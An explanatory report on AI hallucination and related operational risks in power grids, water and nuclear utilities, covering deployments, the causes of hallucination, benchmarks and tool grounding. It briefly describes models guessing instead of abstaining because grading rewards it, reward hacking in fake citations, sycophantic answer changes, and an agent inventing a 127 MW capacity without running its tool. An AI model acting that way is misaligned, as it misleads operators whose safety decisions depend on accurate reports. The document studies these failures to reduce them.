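# Hallucination, emergent behaviour and explainability as operational risks of AI in critical infrastructure

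## Where is AI used in critical infrastructure, and how can its errors cause physical harm?

Critical infrastructure means the systems a society relies on every day, such as electricity, water, gas and transport. Their operators have used statistical models and automatic control for decades. They now also use software that learns from data, such as models that forecast demand or spot failing equipment and, since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, chatbots that answer staff questions or review maintenance plans. These tools save time, but they fail differently from the software around them. They can produce false answers that look right or behave in ways nobody planned, and it is often hard to learn why they gave a particular output. Such a failure in an office usually costs money or causes embarrassment, but on a power grid or in a waterworks it can destroy a transformer or injure someone.

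Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and turbines. A fault in OT can have physical effects, such as opening a valve, whereas a fault in ordinary information technology (IT), which handles records, produces errors such as a wrong bill.

### Where AI sits in a plant or a grid

Engineers often describe an industrial site with the Purdue model, which ranks devices and computers by their distance from the physical process. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian government cyber security agencies, use it in joint guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) to show where AI already runs or could run. Their version numbers the levels from 0 to 5 and combines levels 4 and 5, which leaves five tiers.

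| Level | What sits there | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Source of the measurements that train models |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers that regulate one process | Small pre-trained models that detect local anomalies or balance load |
| 2: local supervisory control | Operators' screens and the data systems behind them | Early warning of equipment trouble |
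| 3: site-wide systems | Archives of plant data, software that coordinates a site | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and company-wide IT | Workflow tools, analysis of exported plant data |

At levels 0 to 3, the AI consists mostly of predictive models, which learn from measurements to forecast, classify or detect. Dziho (2026) built a small one as a demonstration in *Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation for Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability in Texas. It learned from two years of records to predict the state's hourly electricity demand, with an average error of 480 megawatts (MW) against peaks of 70,000 to 85,000 MW.

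Large language models (LLMs) learn from very large amounts of text and produce their answers piece by piece. They are more common on business networks, where they may work on data exported from the utility's OT. An AI agent, unlike a chatbot, chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools, such as searching a database, running a calculation and filing a report. Many agents are built around an LLM.

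The harm an error can cause depends more on how the model's output is used than on the type of model. In advisory use, a person decides whether to act on the output, while in closed-loop use the output controls equipment directly. A simple forecasting model that adjusts a pump automatically may therefore call for more caution than a sophisticated chatbot that searches manuals.

### What utilities run today

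Forecasting is the most established use of AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (ERCOT, 2025) describes two predictive tools that ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, runs. One forecasts the energy stored in batteries across its system, and the other forecasts demand from large flexible customers. Both look ahead two hours, a day and a week, and update every hour. They average the forecasts of seven models, and a neural network provides an additional forecast for some extreme weather. In August 2025, ERCOT still listed LLMs only as a potential use. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reported in December that ERCOT had since begun working with MIT on machine learning for interconnection planning, the studies that come before a new plant or large customer joins the grid.

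In 2025, the California Independent System Operator (California ISO) piloted Genie, a set of AI agents from the software company OATI that use language models to help manage power equipment outages. Power companies send the California ISO hundreds of requests a day to take equipment out of service, and its staff must check how each outage would affect the grid. One agent picks out keywords in free-text notes, another finds similar past outages, and others compile nightly reports. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO’s AI outage management pilot* reports that operators were testing the agents one at a time that July because, according to an OATI vice president, AI systems can hallucinate. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan wrote for the California ISO that the tool's suggestions would remain advisory.

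Genie has since moved into production. In *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an account of a 2026 conference panel, Khuhro says analysts took about 40 hours to review each day's workload of more than 500 new generation requests and 200 new transmission requests. Genie now analyses the next day's 500-plus requests in under eight minutes each night, and reviewers still make the final decision. Khuhro is a senior vice president at OATI, so this is the vendor's account. The reported results cover speed and better displays, but not how often Genie is wrong.

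PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, uses HyperQ, a tool from Google's Tapestry project, to check applications from developers who want to connect new power plants. For example, HyperQ can look for gaps in a developer's proof of control over the site. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, PJM's chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), said that PJM is not talking about autonomous operation of the grid.

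The nuclear industry has so far used AI mainly to find documents. At the end of 2024, the Diablo Canyon plant in California installed Neutron, from the startup Atomic Canyon, on its own computers. The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025) described Neutron as a tool to help workers navigate technical documents. Business Insider (2026) reported an estimate that collecting the paperwork for one valve repair would take 40 days with Neutron instead of about 180. In August 2026 Atomic Canyon launched a second assistant, NIVA, for the wider US fleet. NIVA draws on the industry's shared records, while Neutron works with a single plant's own files, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. Nearly all of the 94 US reactors had the chance to adopt AI in 2026 and most took it, according to an *IEEE Spectrum*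 report quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), but an assistant that retrieves records does not operate a reactor.

AI use in the water sector is harder to assess, because public documents name far fewer deployments there than in electricity. That may change in New York, where the utility regulator ordered electric, gas and water utilities in September 2026 to list every use of AI in their operations, as Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reported. Among the state's electric utilities, the New York Power Authority is already known to use AI to analyse drone data for vegetation management, and Con Edison uses it to look for equipment problems before they affect customers.

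More ambitious uses are still in research. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from a US national laboratory, presents eGridGPT, an assistant that combines LLMs with simulations of the grid to advise control-room operators. Larson (2026), in *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*, reported on work at national laboratories to automate reactor control with AI, a form of closed-loop control. But the LLM tools that utilities use in production, at least those named here, all advise people or handle paperwork. For now, a person would have to fail to catch most LLM errors before they could move any equipment.

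### How these failures differ from bugs and attacks

A hallucination is a plausible output that is false or unsupported by the evidence available to the model. A chatbot that cites a voltage limit found in none of the utility's documents has hallucinated, even if the number is reasonable.

Emergent behaviour is anything a model, or a system containing models, does that its designers did not specify or foresee from its parts. Suppose several companies install battery controllers that respond to the price of electricity, and each works well alone. If the controllers have all learned similar rules, they may switch from charging to discharging at the same moment and suddenly disturb the grid.

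Explainability is the degree to which people can learn why a model gave a particular output. A lack of it makes errors harder to find and correct. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) cites an expert who said that few utilities would be able to work out afterwards which data an AI system had used, what it had done and why.

An ordinary software fault is usually a mistake in the code, which engineers can reproduce, find and correct. A hallucinating LLM may be running exactly as its developers built it, with no faulty line to find. Developers also usually build some randomness into LLMs, so the same question can get a right answer today and a wrong one tomorrow. Emergent behaviour escapes ordinary testing because it can arise even when every component passes its own tests.

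Defenders can look for a cyberattacker's intrusion or block their access, but passwords and firewalls don't stop an authorized AI tool from giving a wrong answer. In the control room, a false reading can look the same whether an intruder planted it or a model generated it, and some safeguards help against both.

### From a wrong number to a blackout

Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, point out that an LLM presents correct and incorrect figures with the same confidence and in the same format. They warn that a misreported limit can carry through into a dispatch decision, which determines which generators run and how hard. In a hypothetical case, a utility wants to take a transmission line out of service tomorrow for repairs. The line's power will shift to a parallel line that can safely carry 900 MW.

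1. **The model.** A reviewer asks an LLM assistant for the parallel line's limit. The assistant returns 1,100 MW, which belongs to a different line. An automatic comparison with the utility's equipment database would stop the error here.
2. **The reviewer.** The number has the right units and a believable size, and hundreds of other requests are waiting. The reviewer approves the outage and copies the figure into the record. Opening the source document would have revealed the mistake.
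3. **The planning software.** Outage records feed market operations and reliability studies, as Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan explain. A study that takes its limits from a separate source would reveal the overload. A study that relies on the copied figure would not.
4. **Dispatch.** The next day, the dispatch program schedules generators in a way that sends 1,000 MW down the line. An operator who sees an overload alarm can still reduce the flow.
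5. **The equipment.** The line is carrying 11% more than its limit. Heating rises with the square of the current, so the wire receives about 23% more heat than it would at the limit. It expands and sags. If it touches a tree, protective relays detect the fault and disconnect the line.
6. **The public.** The 1,000 MW immediately takes other paths. If the neighbouring lines have room, few people notice. If they do not, they may disconnect in turn, and the blackout can reach hospitals, water pumps and traffic signals.

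A single hallucinated number is unlikely to cause physical harm on a power grid, because operators routinely study what would happen if any one line failed and run the system so that it can survive the loss. The greater danger is that several checks depend on the same wrong figure. If the planning study, the alarm threshold and the dispatch program all take their limit from the copied record, none of them will detect the overload.

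ERCOT found that most price anomalies in its real-time market came from erroneous inputs to the dispatch program, and that some problems could go undetected for more than six months. Those were not AI errors, and the harm ERCOT describes was to prices, but erroneous AI output could enter the dispatch program in the same way.

In closed-loop use, no person checks the model's output before it takes effect. For example, if a model directly set the chlorine dose at a waterworks, a fouled sensor could lead it to underestimate how much chlorine the water needs, and the dosing pump would slow within seconds. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that problems with AI that directly influences control can escalate before operators become aware of them.

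Many plants have a further barrier for such cases, called a safety instrumented system. Its separate sensors, logic and actuators bring the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. At the waterworks, an independent analyser could measure the chlorine in the outgoing water, a simple logic unit could compare the reading with a fixed minimum, and a valve could stop the flow. If the safety system shared the model's fouled sensor, one failure would defeat both. Its logic is typically a set of fixed rules that engineers can check in full, not a trained model. Functional safety is the part of physical safety that depends on protective systems like this one acting correctly when needed. Such systems protect only against dangers that engineers foresaw and that a sensor can measure.

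A wrong number from an AI system would do less damage in an office report, where a colleague can usually correct it before anyone acts on it. A power grid, by contrast, must match supply and demand from moment to moment, and relays can disconnect a line before an operator has finished reading the alarm. A utility cannot recall badly treated water that people have already drunk, and a large transformer can take a year or more to replace. Because the parts of a network depend on one another, a failure can also spread to parts that the original error did not directly affect.

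### Missed faults and needless shutdowns

AI can also cause harm by failing to warn of a real danger. In a second demonstration, Dziho trained a model to label points in a local electricity network as normal or at risk of voltage trouble. Of the 45 points in the test set, 21 were at risk. The model found 16 of these and missed 5. It also raised 2 false alarms among the 24 normal points. Its accuracy was 84%, even though it missed almost a quarter of the at-risk points. This was a teaching exercise on a single snapshot of a network, so the figures don't show how well commercial detectors perform.

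Missed faults are harder to stop than false statements because they give a reviewer nothing to check. A reviewer can look up a suspicious limit, but one who works from a list of flagged problems may never open the other records. Speakers discussed this problem at the panel that Khuhro describes, and recommended comparing AI results with older methods, validating each use separately and keeping people as a second line of defence. The last measure works only if people still examine some of the records the model did not flag. Rojas and colleagues note that a missed violation in a study of possible equipment failures can lead to damaged equipment or blackouts.

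Making a detector more sensitive reduces missed faults but usually increases false alarms. This matters most when real faults are rare. Suppose a detector with the same error rates as Dziho's model monitors 10,000 points, of which 100 are at risk. It would find about 76 of those 100 and raise about 825 false alarms, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. Control room operators, who can face floods of 1,000 alarms an hour according to NLR, may overlook a real alarm while checking false ones.

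If the detector can stop equipment by itself, a false alarm can cause a needless shutdown. Stopping is often safe for the machine, and may cause little disruption where a spare pump can take over, but it is not always safe for the public. If a power station shuts down on a false alarm during a winter peak, the grid loses the station's output when people most need heat.

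## Why do AI models produce false outputs that look right?

An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, based on the text so far, then picks one and adds it to the text. In reply to a question about a line's limit, it might give "900" a probability of 40% and "800" a probability of 25%. Because the pick is usually partly random, the model will sometimes give the wrong limit. Unless the developers have connected the model to a database, it does not look the limit up.

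The probabilities come mainly from pretraining, in which developers adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that nothing in that text labels a statement as true or false. Large models rarely misspell words because spelling follows regular patterns, but a pet's birthday follows no pattern, and a sentence with the wrong date reads as smoothly as one with the right date. A fluent answer about line limits shows that the model has learned how engineers write about them, but it is no evidence that the limit it gives is right.

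Researchers have found signals inside AI models that help predict whether an answer is correct. The computer scientist David Bader is therefore probably overstating the problem when he says, in The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), that these systems have no internal mechanism for telling what they know from what they are guessing. But a model with such a signal may still answer when it should decline.

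### Why training produces errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the most influential recent explanation, argues that pretraining would lead to errors even if every sentence in the training text were true. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

Their proof links writing a valid statement to a yes/no test of whether a given statement is valid. Any LLM can take the test: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. The test mixes true statements and random false ones in equal parts. A model that does badly on it must be giving some false statements too much probability or some true ones too little, and either mistake leads to errors in what it writes. The result is a lower bound:

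error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − (valid answers ÷ false answers) − δ

The ratio is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the training text, and pretraining pushes it towards zero. If both terms are negligible, a model that misjudges 10% of the test statements will produce errors at least 20% of the time.

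For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that when many items in a sample appear only once, many others have probably not appeared at all. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, because those appear many times in the training text.

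A utility's own facts are often even less likely than people's birthdays to appear in an LLM's training data. The setting of a particular relay at a substation may be recorded only in a commissioning report that never left the company. A general-purpose LLM trained on thousands of typical relay settings, but not this one, can easily produce a typical value in the right units.

LLMs can get even frequently repeated facts wrong. They are notorious for inventing book and article references, though these often appear in many places. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later *Nature* version of their work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that a neural network simply stores titles less reliably than a database. The form in which a model receives text can also cause errors. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK",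 which has one, partly because LLMs process tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word and counted correctly. False statements in the training text cause further errors.

### Why grading rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers train the model further to be helpful and accurate, which removes many errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that others survive because of how the industry grades models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a person's birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring, while one that abstains has none. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit.

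On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's older o4-mini model answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. Its GPT-5-mini model answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

The proposed remedy is to penalize wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The examiner picks a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

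p − (1 − p) × t/(1−t)

The expected score is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so abstaining is better. At 95%, the expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so answering is better than abstaining.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 80% confidence | Better choice |
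|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | Abstain |

A utility can also start with the harm a wrong answer would do and calculate how confident the assistant must be before it answers. If a wrong line limit would do 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, the assistant should answer only when it is more than 99% likely to be right. A made-up expansion of an acronym in an internal memo does far less harm, so the threshold can be much lower.

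The rule works only if the model's confidence matches its real chance of being right. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the SimpleQA questions with the scoring rule stated. The models generally abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher. At a penalty of 9, a negative score means that fewer than 90% of the answers a model gave were right.

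One simple safeguard is to ask a model the same question twice and abstain if the two answers disagree. When this was tested on GPT-5, it lowered the model's score from 0.49 to 0.42 under ordinary grading, but raised it from 0.05 to 0.28 when each error carried a penalty of 1. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard even though it made the model more reliable.

*AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, found a similar effect. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked first when graders checked only whether responses met the task's requirements. When they also deducted points for hallucinated claims, it fell to fourth, and GPT-5.6 Sol rose from fifth to first.

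### Objections to the explanation

Some researchers think hallucination has a more fundamental cause than grading. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no LLM can answer every possible input correctly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that fundamental limits guarantee some hallucination and that grading amplifies it. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a fixed list and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know". The two positions are compatible because Xu's proof counts any departure from the true answer as a failure, whereas the simple program avoids falsehoods by leaving most questions unanswered. Such a program may suit a utility that needs help with only a narrow set of questions.

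A second objection, noted in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), is that the original analysis does not separate two causes of false answers by experiment. A model may lack the fact, or training may have rewarded it for not abstaining. The 2026 study compares questions about obscure but real items with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to find the answer in both cases, but the honest reply differs. The *Nature* experiment shows which leaderboard grading rules would favour a safeguard, but not how often developers have actually rejected one during training because it lowered accuracy by a point.

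Post-training may also introduce errors. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, a model that seems to accept a correction may only be accommodating the user. If an operator asks "are you sure?" and the model gives a different limit, the operator has therefore learned little about which limit is right.

### Do newer models abstain more?

Some AI models often give a wrong answer when they could abstain. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) asked 36 models 6,000 difficult questions and told them that abstaining was better than answering wrongly. Only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones. The paper's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct. It was 81% for GPT-5 and 64% for Grok 4, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash later reached 91%. Because the rate excludes correct answers, this does not mean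 that 91% of all Gemini 3 Flash's answers were false, as TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* explains.

Two Gemini 4 models have a rate of about 4% on the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. This version has a harder mix of questions, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the change is unlikely to explain such a large fall. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%. This fits OpenAI's remark that a small model can more easily recognize its limits. For example, a model with no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model with a little Māori has to estimate whether its answer is likely to be correct.

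Claude Fable 5.2, the model with the best overall score, answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore answers about 12% of all questions wrongly and abstains or answers only partly on about 9%. A buyer who looks only at the overall score would not see that when the model lacks the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time.

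*I-CALM* (2026) distinguishes methods that train a model to abstain from methods that leave the model unchanged and add rules for when to refuse. Utilities usually buy their models and cannot retrain them, so most can use only the second kind.

### Four kinds of false output

One question in the 2025 test asked for the heating value of coal coke, an industrial fuel. The right answer was 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton. Jackson and colleagues give 28.0 as an example of a wrong answer. It is 13% too high but looks plausible. This is a factual error, one of four kinds of false output that matter to a utility.

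| Kind of error | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Error of fact | A wrong heating value for a fuel | A trusted reference |
| Error against a supplied document | A summary gives a test pressure of 4 bar where the manual has 6 | The manual |
| Invented measurement | An assistant with no link to the sensors reports a transformer's oil temperature as 68 °C | The plant's data archive |
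| Wrong calculation | An assistant leaves out a factor when working out a feeder's load | A calculator or engineering solver |

Invented measurements may be the hardest to notice. If an AI assistant invents an oil temperature of 68 °C for a power transformer, the figure matches an engineer's experience, since the oil is often near that temperature, and no document contradicts it. The engineer would discover the error only by checking whether the assistant had access to the sensor.

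For the last row, suppose a three-phase feeder carries 100 amperes at 11 kilovolts. Its load is √3 × 11 × 100, or about 1,900 kilovolt-amperes. If a model omits the √3, it gets 1,100 kilovolt-amperes, and the feeder appears to have far more spare capacity than it does. Models that write out their steps or use a calculator avoid many of these errors, but a correct calculation on an invented input still gives a false result. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) stresses that work with physical systems requires physical feasibility as well as mathematical precision. For example, each power flow in a report can look reasonable even though the total flowing into a substation does not match the total flowing out.

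Asking the same question several times exposes only some of these errors. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the term confabulation for answers that a model gives without enough knowledge and that often change between attempts. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday. But an error that the model learned from its training text, such as a limit from a withdrawn standard, can be the same every time.

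### How the right manual can lead to a wrong procedure

Many utility assistants search the company's documents first and pass the most relevant passages to the LLM along with the question. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, is a common form of grounding, which means tying an answer to verified data, documents or the results of an engineering solver. It helps with facts missing from the model's training data, but it also adds new steps where errors can occur.

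Suppose a technician asks an LLM how to drain a pump. Section 6 of the manual lists the steps: stop the pump, close the valves on both sides, and open the drain. If the pump carries hot water, staff must first let the casing cool, but that warning is in section 2. The software has split the manual into short passages, and its search returns only section 6, which best matches the question. The LLM repeats the steps correctly and cites the right page. The technician follows them without letting the casing cool, and scalding water comes out of the drain.

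In that case the LLM invented nothing, and checking the answer against the retrieved passage would reveal no error. In other cases, such as when the passage breaks off after the second step, the model may invent a third based on the general pattern of such procedures. Google Cloud describes this weakness in standard systems that search only once, which may find one of several documents needed for an answer and guess the rest. Kalai and colleagues add that ordinary grading still rewards guessing when a search fails to settle the question.

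The manual can also be correct and complete but not apply. It may describe an earlier version of the pump, or the plant may have added a bypass pipe without the manufacturer's knowledge. If the technician's question does not mention the bypass, neither the model nor the manual can account for it. Better search will not fix this, but asking the technician which pump they are standing next to might.

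### What goes wrong in predictive models

A predictive model does not hallucinate in the strict sense, because it returns only a number or a label rather than statements or citations. But its output can still be badly wrong without any outward sign, often because the input differs from the cases it was trained on, a problem that also affects LLMs.

A load forecaster might be trained on data from two mild winters in which the temperature never fell below −5 °C. Demand reached 60,000 MW at that temperature, and near that point it rose by 1,000 MW for each degree of cooling. If a storm then brings −15 °C, heat pumps lose efficiency and switch on backup electric heaters, so demand rises by 1,500 MW per degree and reaches 75,000 MW.

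The forecast depends on the model's design. One common type sorts past hours into groups and returns the average for the group that fits best. It has no group for −15 °C, so it uses the coldest one and predicts about 60,000 MW, which is 15,000 MW too low. A model that extends the straight line predicts 70,000 MW, which is still 5,000 MW too low. Using a model outside the range of its training data is called extrapolation. If the software calculates its margin of error from ordinary days, the operator may see "60,000 MW, plus or minus 1,000" during the storm. Averaging several forecasts, as ERCOT does, helps little if the models were all trained on the same mild winters.

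Faulty sensors can cause a similar error by giving a sound model false input. If ice leaves the main weather station's reading stuck at −2 °C, the model will forecast demand of about 57,000 MW, as on an ordinary cold day. That forecast looks more normal than an accurate one would, so it is less likely to attract attention.

Models have few examples of **rare events** to learn from, and errors on those events barely change average scores. If a forecaster were wrong by 15,000 MW in every hour of a one-day storm, its average error over two years (17,520 hours) would rise by about 21 MW. Dziho's Texas forecaster had an average error of 480 MW, so a change of that size would be easy to overlook.

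A winter storm can also distort the data used to train the next version of a demand-forecasting model. If the grid operator has to cut off customers to prevent a wider collapse, the meters record only the electricity people received, which is less than they wanted. A model trained on those records without correction may predict that demand falls in extreme cold.

**Drift** is a change in the plant or its data that makes a model less accurate than when engineers tested it. It is usually gradual and may not look unusual on any single day. New rooftop solar panels reduce the demand that a utility must meet at noon, while electric cars and data centres add to it, so the same temperature no longer corresponds to the same demand. In a waterworks, a pump's normal vibration changes as it wears. A replacement sensor may read two degrees higher than the old one.

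A model can also cause drift when staff act on its predictions. If a maintenance model prompts staff to replace bearings early, fewer bearings fail, and the next version has fewer failures to learn from. LLMs can also become outdated, because their training text stays fixed while a utility keeps revising its procedures. An assistant that gave the correct switching sequence in spring can repeat it in autumn, after engineers have rebuilt the substation and the sequence is no longer correct.

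## How often are LLMs wrong about power systems, and how much do verified tools help?

How often an LLM is wrong depends heavily on the question, so its score on general trivia is a poor guide to its reliability on a power grid. Chowdhury, Rahman and Li published *PS-HalluBench* in November 2026, and they believe it is the first hallucination benchmark for power systems. They wrote 200 questions by hand, 40 in each of five categories, and put them to ten LLMs. The models had no search, solver or other tools, and the prompt did not encourage them to abstain or to challenge a question.

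Two authors independently prepared the reference answers, using numerical solvers for the calculations, and then compared them. Two authors also graded all 2,000 responses without knowing which model had written each one. They agreed on 97.85% of the grades and settled the other 43 by discussion.

| Category | What the model had to do | Correct, ten models | Correct, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Calculate an electrical quantity or find the best operating decision | 31.0% | 60.0% |
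| Topology | Work out which parts of a network connect to which | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| Constraints | Find every violated voltage, line or generator limit | 21.75% | 62.5% |
| False premise | Judge whether an assumption in the question is valid | 55.25% | 87.5% |
| Abstention | Judge whether there is enough information to answer | 58.75% | 87.5% |
| All | | 39.35% | 73.5% |

The low score on constraints partly reflects strict grading. A response failed if it missed a single violation, reported one that did not exist or named the wrong component. Engineers would want this strictness because a list that omits one overload can be worse than no list.

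The overall figure of 39.35% is an average across ten models, six of which are small by current standards, with 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or fewer. GPT-5.4 scored 73.5%, GPT-5.1 61.0% and Qwen3.5-27B 55.0%, while the other seven averaged about 29%. GPT-5.4's result is therefore a better guide for a utility than the average, though GPT-5.4 still got 15 of the 40 constraint questions wrong. The test did not include the newest frontier models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and the Gemini 4 models, which may well do better. Each model answered each question only once, and with 40 questions per category, a model's score in one category could be off by about 15 percentage points either way.

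Models did much worse when the right response was to decline. They were correct on 77.89% of the answerable questions in the abstention category but only 41.43% of the unanswerable ones. One question describes a line without losses between two buses (junctions in the network) with voltages of 1.00 and 1.01 times the nominal value, and asks which way the power flows. The tempting answer is from the higher voltage to the lower, as in a battery circuit. On an alternating-current line, however, the power is

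P = V₁V₂ sin(δ) ÷ X

where X is a property of the line and δ is the angle by which one voltage wave runs ahead of the other. The direction depends on the sign of δ, which the question does not give. The correct reply is that nobody can tell from these data. Models have an incentive to guess in such cases, as the previous section explained, and a control-room question with a missing reading is just this kind of case.

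### What a solver and verified network data add

Chowdhury and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4, the best of the ten models, two kinds of help. In one experiment, it had to place one to three small generators on a local network to minimize power losses while keeping voltages near nominal. The 40 scenarios were separate from the benchmark's 200 questions, and the largest had 2,278 possible placements. GPT-5.4 could submit up to ten placements to a power-flow solver, a program that calculates voltages and flows from the laws of physics. The solver scored each placement but did not generate any.

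| Method | Found the best placement | Average gap from the best | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 20% | 9.4% | 147 s |
| GPT-5.4 and solver, one round of ten | 42.5% | 11.0% | 79 s |
| GPT-5.4 and solver, two rounds of five | 55% | 3.8% | 177 s |
| GPT-5.4 and solver, five rounds of two | 70% | 2.9% | 445 s |
| Random choice and solver | 23% | 8.9% | 0.03 s |
| Simple heuristic and solver | 55% | 21.8% | 0.02 s |

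GPT-5.4 had the same ten solver calls in all three solver-assisted runs, so the rise from 42.5% to 70% came from seeing results and trying again. But a simple heuristic using the same solver achieved much of the total gain without an LLM. It ranks locations by downstream demand and position on the feeder, and it found the best placement in 55% of scenarios. GPT-5.4 beat it by six scenarios out of 40. The heuristic's placements were also further from the best on average, so GPT-5.4 was safer when it was wrong.

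The solver is fast enough that neither may be necessary. Ten calculations take about 0.024 seconds, so checking all 2,278 placements would take around six seconds, or somewhat longer on a large feeder. GPT-5.4 took more than seven minutes. A utility with this exact problem should try every option and use an LLM, if at all, to set up the study and explain the result.

The other experiment repeated the 40 topology questions with verified data on how the networks connect. GPT-5.4's score rose from 70% to 97.5%. It corrected 11 of its 12 errors and made no new ones. Most of the gain came from 30 questions about standard test networks that researchers share. Without the verified data, the model had to recall those networks from training. The other ten questions already listed the connections, and the model had answered nine of them correctly without help, so it could mostly read a network correctly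 when given the connections. This is encouraging for utilities with accurate records, because their networks are unlikely to be in any model's training data.

### A capacity of 127 MW that was really 3.9 MW

A solver helps only if the model uses it. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes an LLM agent that studies whether a new power plant or large load can connect to the grid without breaking its limits. One of the agent's eleven tools searches for the largest load or generator that a bus can take. When asked for the maximum load at bus 14 of a standard 118-bus test network, the model DeepSeek-R1 gave a figure of about 127 MW without running the search. This invented figure was about 33 times the search tool's answer of 3.9 MW.

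Grid-Mind, which dates from February 2026, has three layers of defence against such inventions:

1. The prompt tells the model never to state a specific value for a piece of grid equipment unless it came from a simulation in the current conversation or is a well-known published standard. The model can fail to follow this.
2. Ordinary code looks for questions about capacity before the LLM sees them. If it finds one, it runs the search tool directly. The tool tries the middle of the possible range, discards the half that cannot contain the limit, and repeats. It needs eight or nine full studies to narrow a range of 0–500 MW to within 1 MW.
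3. After the LLM has replied, another piece of code scans the text for patterns such as a number followed by "MW". If the agent ran no analytical tool during that turn, the code adds a warning that the figure may be ungrounded.

The second layer is the strongest because the LLM cannot skip the tool on questions that the code recognizes. But it covers only questions about capacity. The third layer applies more broadly but is easier to bypass. It can miss a number in unusual phrasing, and one call to a relevant tool exempts every figure in the reply, including any that the tool did not produce.

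Shamseldein tested the second and third layers by switching them off. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 each answered eight capacity questions with the layers on and eight with them off. Neither model invented a number in either condition, so the test showed no reduction in fabrication. The instructions in the prompt may have been enough to prevent it, but Shamseldein did not test the models without them. Eight questions are also too few to rule out a serious problem. A model that invented answers to 30% of such questions would still invent none in a set of eight about 6% of the time. The layers did cut DeepSeek-R1's average response time from 94 seconds to 28.

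Another safeguard is to make the agent ask for missing details. When a request left out the bus, the size or the type of connection, an earlier version of Grid-Mind often made an assumption and ran the study anyway. It handled only 2 of 15 such requests correctly. After Shamseldein added a fixed rule that makes the agent ask for the missing detail, it handled all 15 correctly. However, the agent sometimes asks unnecessarily. On complete requests for a new load, it chose the right action in only 5 of 8 cases.

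The 3.9 MW figure comes from Grid-Mind's own simulations, which use simplified screening criteria. Shamseldein has not yet compared them with a utility's reference studies. The figure is far better grounded than 127 MW, but an engineer should not approve a connection based on it alone.

### How well agents choose and use tools

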